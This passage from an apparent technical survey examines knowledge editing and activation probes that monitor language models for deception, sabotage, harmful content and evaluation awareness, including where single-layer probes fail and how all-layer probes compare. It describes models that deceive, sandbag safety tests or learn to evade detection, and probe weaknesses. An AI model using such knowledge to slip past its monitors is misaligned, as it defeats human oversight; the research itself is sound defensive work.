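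| Model | Edited question | Rephrased question | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.5% | 81.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.3% | 89.9% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.4% | 88.0% | 52.0% |

The last column shows portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact elsewhere, for instance as a step in reasoning. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the edit, because a model can also fail to draw conclusions from facts it learned in training.

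The choice of layer had its clearest effect on rephrased questions in GPT-2 XL, where picking layers at random lowered the score from 81.5% to 59.2%. In Llama 2, editing random layers worked almost as well on the edited question itself but scored about 9 points lower when the question was rephrased, so testing only the original wording can miss a poor choice of layer.

None of the studies cited here tests edits on multi-hop questions, but single-layer edits will probably fail on some of them. As in the earlier two-hop example, a model that works out "France" late needs another copy of the fact about its capital in a higher layer. If someone edits only layer 10 to make the capital Lyon, that copy will still produce "Paris". Editing several layers might work in more of these cases, if they include late enough layers.

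### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material such as web text, film reviews and instructions. The model generally lost edited facts more readily than facts from its original training.

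One possible reason is that an edit sits in one or a few layers, while the model's original knowledge is spread over many. Their other experiments partly support this. When they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers above 40, the edited facts survived as well as the original ones. When they trained just five neighbouring layers, an edit at layer 10 was damaged most if that layer was in the middle of the group. However, MEMIT's edits survived less well than ROME's, even though MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. MEMIT was also inserting ten facts at a time instead of one, so this comparison can't show whether spreading an edit helps it survive.

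Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a larger test with 254 combinations of models, editing methods and kinds of fine-tuning. Most edits weakened, but by very different amounts. In Llama 2 7B, they made 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to avoid directions the model already uses, and then varied which layers they fine-tuned:

| Layers fine-tuned | Successful edits |
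|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All | 90.6% |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% |
| Only the other layers | 60.3% |

Here an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. Training only the unedited layers damaged the edits much more than training every layer did, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues had expected. They suggest that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more. An edit also relies on other layers to supply the right key and to carry the new value to the output, so changes elsewhere can break it.

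This seems to contradict Wen and Zhang, who found that freezing the edited layer helped. But they trained only some of the other layers, and the edits were safest when those layers were far from the edited one. Cheng and colleagues trained all the unedited layers, including those next to the edits. They also used a different model and made far more edits.

When an edit disappears, the old answer doesn't always return. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". In another case, the original answer came back. Developers who use edits to correct a model should therefore test them again after any later training. They also can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove an edit someone else hid, since over 90% of the edits in the table survived training of all layers.

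### Models of different depth

The same study allows a rough comparison of three models. Each had 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, followed by fine-tuning with LoRA:

| Model | Layers | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 99.3% | 84.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 93.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 93.1% | 54.5% |

Edits survived best in GPT-J, the model with the fewest layers, but the three models differ in many ways besides depth. GPT-2 XL has about a quarter as many parameters as the other two, and all three learned from different data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger feed-forward matrices protect its edits. Some of the results in their tables are also inconsistent. For the same 1,000 edits in GPT-J after full fine-tuning, one table implies a loss of 0.3% and another gives 16.9%.

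None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of depth on ablation or editing. The Hydra study used one model, and the others compared models that differ in width, training data and design as well as depth. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their number of layers, make the same edits at the same relative depth, and measure how large each edit had to be and how much other knowledge it damaged.

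## What a probe at one layer detects and misses

A probe at one layer only has to read the residual stream there, while an edit to one layer has to outweigh what all the other layers add. But the information the probe needs may be missing at that layer, or may take a form that the probe's training data didn't cover. Most tests of how often this happens use probes that detect lies.

### Training a linear probe

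To train a linear probe, researchers first turn its score, $w \cdot h_\ell + b$, into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

They then choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise, over $N$ labelled examples,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. Without it, training would have little to go on, because a state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers and a training set may have only a few hundred examples. Many different sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies*, and they can disagree about anything new.

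A message has many tokens, each with its own state, so a probe also needs a rule for combining those states. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Averaging over all the tokens worked best, especially with learned weights, while reading only the last token consistently worked badly.

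Developers then need a threshold, commonly the score that flags 1% of ordinary, harmless conversations. With 10,000 such conversations, this is the 100th-highest score. The best probe in the high-stakes study had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but at a 1% false alarm rate it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best language-model monitor detected 55%.

A threshold can also fail in a new setting even if the ranking is still good. If every score there is 3 points lower, lies still score higher than honest answers and the AUROC stays the same, but all the lies may fall below the threshold.

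### Choosing a layer

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and such a probe can be trained on any of them. Picking the layer with the best score on the test data would exaggerate the result, because some of the 80 noisy scores will be high by luck. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured the exaggeration in 16 models, with 12 layers to choose from in each. It was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy and was no larger in deeper models.

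A more serious problem is that probes at different layers often score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 of the model's 32. Its developers chose layer 12. When cross-validation scores are all this close to perfect, they don't show which of the ten layers would work best on a kind of deception missing from the training data.

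The best relative depth for a probe also varies between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the layer where probes best detect hallucinations is 9% of the way up GPT-2 Small and 85% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why one layer can be enough

The case against single-layer probes is that a deep model spreads its reasoning over many layers, and a probe reads only one. By this argument, the probe misses most of the reasoning, and it misses more as models get deeper.

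A probe at one layer can detect a computation spread over many earlier layers, because the residual stream accumulates what each layer writes. If a computation is spread evenly over layers 10 to 40, a probe at layer 40 reads the total, even if each layer added little. In the toy calculation for ensemble averaging, spreading the computation over more layers made the signal clearer.

The worry survives if any of these is true:

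- The step that decides the behaviour happens above the probed layer.
- A layer erases the signal before it reaches the probe.
- The signal points in a different direction at the probed layer than at the layer where the probe was fitted.
- The signal is at token positions that the probe doesn't read.

Extra depth doesn't necessarily cause any of these problems. If a deeper model is a stretched version of a shallower one, as the matching of the two Qwen2.5 models suggested, the signal should be readable at about the same relative depth in both. The question is how often these problems occur in real models.

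### A lie detector a quarter of the way up

One of the best-known single-layer detectors comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B at layer 22 of 80. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used answers from simple role-playing scenarios.

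The probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they flagged 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

This probe has no access to what the top 58 layers add at the current token, so its results make it hard to argue that a probe at one fairly low layer must miss deception. However, the setting makes detection easier. The model's prompt contains the reasons for deceiving, so early layers can already respond to them. The probe also reads the response as the model writes it, so the top layers' effect on the choice of earlier tokens reaches the probe through the text.

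Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the performance too weak for a robust defence. The probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. It also scored honest answers in scenarios about deception higher than ordinary chat, so it may partly detect the topic of deception rather than the act. If so, the false alarm rate would be higher than 1% in conversations that mention deception, because the threshold was set using chat unrelated to deception.

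### Steps above the probed layer

The layer a probe needs to read depends on what it is meant to detect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell true statements from false ones. For simple facts, such as which country Paris is in, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For sums, and for statements that required counting cities in a list, the probes worked only at much higher layers. A probe on a low layer could therefore catch a false claim about geography but miss one about arithmetic.

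Probes at low layers weren't reliable even on facts. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not", so it rated nearly every true one as false. A low-layer probe might learn, for example, that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is enough to judge the plain statements but gives the wrong answer when "not" is added. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing on held-out statements of the original kind didn't reveal it, because the probe scored almost perfectly on them at layer 4.

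In larger models, more of some signals may appear in late layers. Acharya and colleagues trained probes on 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find information about a word's spelling, such as the last letter of "cat". In a sentence that asked nothing about spelling, the word's own tokens already held this information, about 70% of it in the embedding, and the amount didn't grow reliably with model size.

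When the prompt asked for the letter, a second signal appeared at the position where the model would answer. It grew with model size, but only in the later layers. In the first quarter of the stack there was no detectable growth. The table shows how far probes beat a baseline that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Last letter of a word | At the word, no question asked | At the answer position, after the question |
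|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 34.4 | 43.4 |

A probe in the first quarter of the layers would miss most of what distinguishes the larger model here. It would still be somewhat useful, because some information about the last letter reaches the answer position about 10% of the way through the layers in models of every size.

The study compares models by parameter count, not number of layers, so it can't show that depth causes the growth. Acharya and colleagues also leave open whether the late layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens, or only convert existing information into a format that a linear probe can read. The results are about spelling and may not hold for deception.

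Results for a more safety-relevant signal point the other way. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) identifies the layer that best separates test prompts from real-use prompts. That layer was 96–97% of the way up in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2–3% of the way up in those with 14 and 32 billion. Gemma 2 models showed a similar but smaller shift, while in the two Llama models the best layer was in the middle.

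In the 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the probe scored best at the entrance to layer 1, with an AUROC of 0.754. The residual stream contains only token embeddings there, and the probe averages over the whole prompt, so it can only have detected which words the prompts used. The layer with the best score may therefore be the one where a shortcut works best. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models might represent the difference more abstractly from early on, but this result makes that unlikely for Qwen.

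### Signals that fade

An intermediate layer is usually better to read than the last one, which would not be the case if the stream only accumulated information. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the states at every layer of several models as inputs for 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

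They think the last layer becomes too specialised in predicting the next token. This fits the pruning results, in which removing the top layers hardly harmed text encoders. In a presentation of the work, Skean and colleagues advise testing layers between 20% and 70% of the way up. But these tasks depend on a text's general meaning, and a monitor may need to detect something that the model works out only near the top.

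Acharya and colleagues cite two studies of counting. In one, models represented the right count early and suppressed it late, and in the other, a late feed-forward step overwrote a correct count. In the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next word similarly replaced the hidden arithmetic. A probe on the top layer could miss both the counts and the arithmetic.

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model has erased the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined models that treat "allies" and "rivals" differently. One model, after training with rewards, never answered rivals truthfully. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies failed completely at some layers when applied to rivals, but a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation at the same layer recovered the truth perfectly. The first probe's weights worked only with allies.

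The two explanations call for different fixes. If a layer has erased the signal, a developer has to move the probe to a different layer. Moving the probe may not help if the signal is still there, and the probe needs better training data instead.

### Directions that drift

The vector for a concept usually points in different directions at different layers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that a mathematical concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and that the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors made from randomly chosen texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift comes from the residual stream as a whole and not from particular concepts. The relations between concepts hardly changed from layer to layer, which suggests that much of the drift is a single transformation applied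 to all the vectors.

Other studies found faster drift. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most directions related to risk had a similarity of about 0.5 to their counterparts two layers away and almost no similarity to those eight layers away. The models had only 28 to 34 layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed concepts through the band of layers where they take shape and found an average similarity of 0.285 between the start and end of the band.

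Suppose a probe trained at one layer separates the average scores of lies and honest answers by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If someone then uses it at a layer where the right direction has a cosine similarity of 0.285 with the probe's direction, and the noise is equal in all directions, the gap shrinks to 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.79.

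Developers can avoid this loss by training the probe at the layer where they will use it. Drift is mainly a problem when they reuse one set of probe weights at several layers. Otherwise, it matters much less than the other three conditions.

### Signals at other tokens

Even at a good layer, a probe can perform poorly if it reads the wrong token. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and trained probes to predict whether the model would deceive. At layer 35 of 80, probes that read the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer, had an AUROC of 0.604. Probes at the same layer that read the tokens of the answer reached 0.981.

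The gap may exist because the decision to deceive forms only after the model has begun to write, because it forms in layers above 35, or because a linear probe can't detect the early signal. The result also depends on another AI model's labels for which answers were deceptive. A monitor built this way could stop a deceptive answer partway through but could not reliably predict one.

Longer texts make the choice of tokens harder. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs performed worse when they moved from short to long inputs. One likely reason is that averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a few. If 20 tokens each score 10 points higher, the average rises by 1 in a 200-token message but by only 0.01 in a 20,000-token message. Using the highest token score instead would avoid this, but any single odd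 token could then cause a false alarm.

### Wrong layer or wrong training data

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie for reasons other than the layer it reads. Another researcher tried the Apollo method on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, reading each at the same relative depth as Apollo did. The tests used three of Apollo's datasets: role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. On held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on, the average probe had an AUROC of about 0.9. Across 30 tests on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

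All five probes trained on role-playing data usually scored underperforming answers lower than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The role-playing data consists of free-form dialogue and the underperformance data consists of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. The small models were also given answers that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. Every test used the same relative depth, so this experiment alone can't show whether probes at another layer would have done better.

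Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested that possibility on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. An online summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes how Kumar separated the effect of the layer from other causes, by comparing three probes on a new dataset:

- one trained on the old data and used at the layer that suits the old data best;
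- the same weights, moved to the layer that suits the new data best;
- new weights, trained on the old data at that second layer.

If a bad choice of layer explained the failure, the retrained probe should do much better than the original. According to the summary, changing the layer instead lowered the AUROC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. The retrained probe is more informative than the one with moved weights, which would fail from drift alone. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception have different geometry inside the model.

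Changing the training data had a much larger effect. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's, the average AUROC of the 27-billion-parameter model's probe fell to 0.485. After Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four rose to 0.983. The 4-billion-parameter model showed nearly the same recovery, so the larger model's worse result came from narrow training data, not its size. All the main datasets used prompts to induce deception, so it is unclear how well these results carry over to models that deceive unprompted.

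Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, put numbers on the different causes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned from factual statements that appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained:

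| Choice | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The 2.7% figure comes from comparing only layers 20, 25 and 31, which all lie between about half and three-quarters of the way up a 42-layer model. This comparison can't detect the kind of failure that Poulis and colleagues found in layers near the bottom. It does show that, within this range, improving the training instructions helps much more than moving the probe.

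Instructions that matched the type of deception raised the AUROC by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets. On one dataset, in which models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results on it. They also trained probes at layer 20 on each of the ten datasets. On nine datasets, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples, so layer 20 contained enough information to separate the answers, although some of that information may have been specific to each dataset.

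Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar pattern at two depths of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The test lies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The table compares the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe with that of a probe trained on the same type of lie as in the test:

| Type of lie | Ordinary probe, 20% / 66% depth | Probe trained on this type, 20% / 66% depth |
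|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows hazardous facts | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Training on the right type of lie helped in every row, and in nearly every row it helped more than changing the layer did. The comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary probe, because the probe trained on the right type of lie was applied to the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. The choice of layer still mattered in some cases. Moving to a higher layer helped with the first two types of lie but halved the ordinary probe's score for wrong answers.

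The last row shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Al Zami and colleagues report that on Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe at layer 20 also failed on this type of lie, with an AUROC of 0.12, while a probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well. Layer 20 may have been the wrong layer, or the middle-layer probe may have responded to the wording of the lies. Of the 139 lies, 125 were statements that the model didn't know something, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. At the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the middle-layer probe caught none of these lies.

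To rule out the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording. They built a new direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. A middle layer can therefore reveal a lie that the text doesn't, but not reliably.

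More data helps only if it is varied. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), adding examples of one type of lie lowered the AUROC on other types by an average of 0.015 to 0.028. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues drew their examples evenly from 28 families of data, and their probes got better at detecting hidden sabotage as the number of examples grew. These probes read several layers, so the result supports using varied data but doesn't show whether it helps a probe that reads only one layer.

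*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests why probes trained on narrow data generalize poorly. The directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training set, while other directions in the same states generalize better. When a language model helped choose those other directions, the probe closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. *False Sense of Security* (2026) similarly found that probes for malicious requests rely on surface patterns.

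For middle layers, then, training data explains more of the known failures than layer choice does. The two causes also interact, since the statements with "not" were absent from the training data at every layer but misled the probe only at the low ones. A good layer seems to make the probe less likely to learn some shortcuts, but varied data is still needed to rule out the rest.

### Information the model doesn't use

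A probe that works in every test may still be reading something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In *When and How Long?* (2026), models had to work out the time between two dates, and a probe could read the day of the year almost perfectly from one layer. Removing the direction the probe used had no effect on the answers, but removing a different set of four directions at the same layer made the model unable to do the task.

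Removing a probe's direction sometimes changes the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a truth probe at layer 20 did so on 18.1% of statements. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction hurt performance more than removing any of 200 comparable random directions, but the information was still in the state afterwards. If a removal has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the information, so researchers need to train a new probe after the removal to check what is left.

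Adding a direction can also fail. In the experiments with allies and rivals, the probe fitted to both kinds of conversation read the truth perfectly, but adding small amounts of its direction to the stream never made the reward-trained model tell rivals the truth in 1,000 trials at each amount.

A monitor can work by reading a signal that doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the signal reliably accompanies it. But the signal could disappear while the behaviour continues, for example after further training, in a new kind of task, or if the model learned to avoid detection. Tests on familiar examples would not reveal this, because the signal and the behaviour still occur together there.

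The best place to detect deception may be a poor place to steer the model. In Luikham's study, the last token of the prompt was nearly useless for detecting spontaneous deception, but it supplied the best steering vectors. Researchers applied these vectors at layers 19 to 32 in scenarios where the model had made something up. A vector from instructed deception made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 86% for one from spontaneous deception and 35% for random vectors. There were few such scenarios, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference from random vectors is large.

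## Monitors that read many layers

A monitor that reads every layer doesn't require choosing a single one, and it can use signals that form near the last layer or that later layers erase. But it usually has more weights to train and needs more labelled examples. Anthropic has tested safety probes that read all layers, while Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read one. Hardly any published comparisons change only the number of layers read.

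### Ways to combine layers

On the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, a last-token probe at one layer has 3,584 weights. The most direct way to read all layers is to join their states into one long vector and train a linear probe on it:

$$s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{28} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b$$

This takes 28 times as many weights, or 100,352.

Developers can also train a separate probe on each layer and average the scores. The total number of weights is the same, but training fits only 3,584 of them at a time, and all 28 probes can learn from the same examples. The average should therefore need no more labels than a single-layer probe.

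A much smaller option is to learn one weight per layer, compute the weighted average of the 28 states, and train a probe on the result. This takes only 3,584 + 28 = 3,612 weights. However, it works well only if the signal points in a similar direction at every layer that matters, and that direction changes from layer to layer. Training a separate probe on each layer and applying the 28 weights to the probes' scores avoids this problem.

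Joining needs the most labels but is the most flexible, because the probe can compare layers. Suppose the topic of a conversation adds the same amount, between 0 and 10 units, to the score at layers 10 and 20, and a lie adds 1 more unit at layer 20 only. Separate probes can hardly detect the lie because the topic changes the score much more than the lie does, and averaging their scores doesn't help. A joined probe can subtract the layer 10 score from the layer 20 score, which leaves 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer.

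Because layers only add to the residual stream, this subtraction isolates what layers 11 to 20 added. In this way, a joined probe can read what any group of layers added, even if later layers erase it.

### An all-layer probe on Claude

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a joined probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token as the model writes. In training, they averaged its scores over windows of 16 tokens so that one odd token could not flag a whole conversation.

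They also weighted the training loss towards the windows with the highest scores. Each label applies to a whole conversation, so when a harmful conversation begins harmlessly, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the beginning a low score. With their weighting, a window with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so low scores early on add almost nothing to the loss.

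Researchers tested probes that read different numbers of layers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards. With thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

This is the most direct evidence for reading more layers, because the number of layers seems to be the only thing that changed. But it comes from one model and one kind of harm. Probes on more layers also have more weights, so the result doesn't show whether the extra layers held information that the other layers lacked.

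### Predicting probe error from model size and labels

Wu and Wei compared the same all-layer design with a last-token probe on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes on ten amounts of data, from 32 labelled examples to a million.

Existing safety datasets were too easy for this. A classifier that only counted words could partly separate the two classes, with an AUROC of at least 0.70, on all 14 public datasets that Wu and Wei could check. On half of them, the all-layer probe reached 0.90 with 32 labels. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes becomes harmless when it asks about "stage money" instead.

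The table shows results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 models. Error is again 1 minus the AUROC.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | Error after doubling model size | Labels needed at 7B for an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The object of a factual statement | × 0.86 | 6,200 |
| Sycophancy | Whether the claim the assistant agrees with is true | × 0.75 | 870 |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the same content | × 0.89 | 2,600 |
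| General harm | A few words of a request | × 0.75 | 96 |
| Jailbreak | The same words, inside a jailbreak template or a code | × 0.87 | 5,000 |
| Prompt injection | The same words, inside data that an agent reads | × 0.88 | 250 |

With a million labels, the error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.056 in the 72-billion one. Wu and Wei describe this with a power law, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions:

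$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For truth on Qwen2.5, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22. The law held in every model family, but the slopes differed a good deal. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3.

Their other law describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards this floor as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

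The constant $B$ is about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. A probe gets halfway to its floor when $D\sqrt{N}$ equals $B$, which happens at about 1,240 labels for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 10,000 labels, the formula predicts an error of 0.14 for that model, but the measured error fell to 0.15 only at about 16,000 labels. The formula is therefore useful for planning but not exact, and it was typically off by 0.03 on this dataset.

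When fitted to the smaller models of a family, the size laws predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Some of these predictions are easy to get right because neighbouring models are often similar. To check for this, Wu and Wei compared the laws with a baseline that assumes the next model has the same error as the last one. The size laws came within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

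### One layer or all of them

The last-token probe needs far fewer labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, its fitted halfway point is about 110 labels, compared with 1,240 for the all-layer probe. After that, the probe improves more slowly, and Wu and Wei had to add another constant to the formula to describe this.

On the truth dataset, the last-token probe was better at every model size when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the largest model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe first outperformed it at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the laws fitted to smaller models predicted that the two error curves would cross at 9,300 labels, and they crossed at 9,100.

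Once the all-layer probe was ahead, its lead was largest on the smallest model. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 in AUROC at 0.5 billion parameters, but by less than 0.005 at 32 and 72 billion. The other families and tasks suggest a similar trend, since the all-layer probe improved less with model size than the last-token probe did in 22 of 30 combinations. If a single-layer probe missed more of the processing in larger models, the lead from reading all layers should have grown with model size.

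Choosing a good layer also mattered less in larger models. Wu and Wei used 100,000 labels to train last-token probes at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using it instead of the last layer lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest.

### Tokens and width

The all-layer probe reads every token, while the other probe reads only the last one, so the all-layer probe may be ahead for reasons unrelated to how many layers it reads.

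Another experiment by Wu and Wei suggests that reading more tokens matters a great deal. They trained a probe on one layer to weight the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, this probe's error was lower than the last-token probe's by 0.046 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.040 at 7 billion. The all-layer probe had not yet caught up with the last-token probe at either size. On the 32-billion-parameter model with a million labels, the extra tokens still lowered the error by 0.008, more than the all-layer probe's lead of less than 0.005. These runs used a smaller test set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but reading more tokens at one layer could explain much of the all-layer probe's advantage.

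The extra weights alone are a less likely explanation, because the AUROC hardly changed when Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe with a small neural network on the same layer.

The other problem is that larger models are usually wider as well as deeper. The study includes three pairs of models in which both models have the same number of layers but differ in size, such as the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Across these pairs and the six datasets, the all-layer probe's error was about 30% lower on the larger model, as the size law predicts, so a model can become easier to probe without having more layers.

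The number of layers was also the worst predictor of error when Wu and Wei compared it with parameters, width and the number of probe weights. In a fit that included both parameters and layers, more layers went with slightly higher error at a given parameter count. This is very weak evidence that depth makes probing harder, because adding the number of layers to the fit didn't improve its predictions.

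### ForeSight and feature selection

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, tried to predict from the first token of a response whether the whole response would be harmful. Their detector, also called ForeSight, reads the states of many layers at that token and compresses them in several steps:

- At each layer, it trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
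- It keeps the dimensions with the largest weights, up to 35% of the total weight.
- It groups dimensions that rise and fall together and averages each group.
- It scales each layer's result by how well that layer's classifier did on validation data, so the worst layer counts for nothing.
- It joins the results and passes them to a small neural network.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ForeSight averaged an F1 of 73.1 over five benchmarks. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect. A probe on the last layer scored 60.9, while one on the layer chosen as best scored only 59.9, so the choice of layer was evidently unreliable.

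Reading more layers doesn't explain all of the 13-point gap, because the single-layer probes also had no feature selection. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared ForeSight with a detector that used the full joined states, and found that selecting and grouping dimensions raised the score from roughly 74 to 79. On Mistral-7B, the same steps raised F1 from 80.0 to 88.3.

Feature selection might therefore account for 5 to 8 of the 13 points. The rest is at most a rough upper limit on what the extra layers added, because the figures come from different benchmarks and models. There were also only 408 to 792 usable responses per benchmark for Llama. With so few examples, compression probably helps a joined probe a lot, since it leaves about 650 numbers to weight instead of tens of thousands. To separate the effect of selection from that of the extra layers, the researchers would have to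 apply the same selection to a single layer.

### Learned weights over tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the probe choose both tokens and layers for each prompt. It first combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers. The simplest learned version gives each state $x_i$ a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

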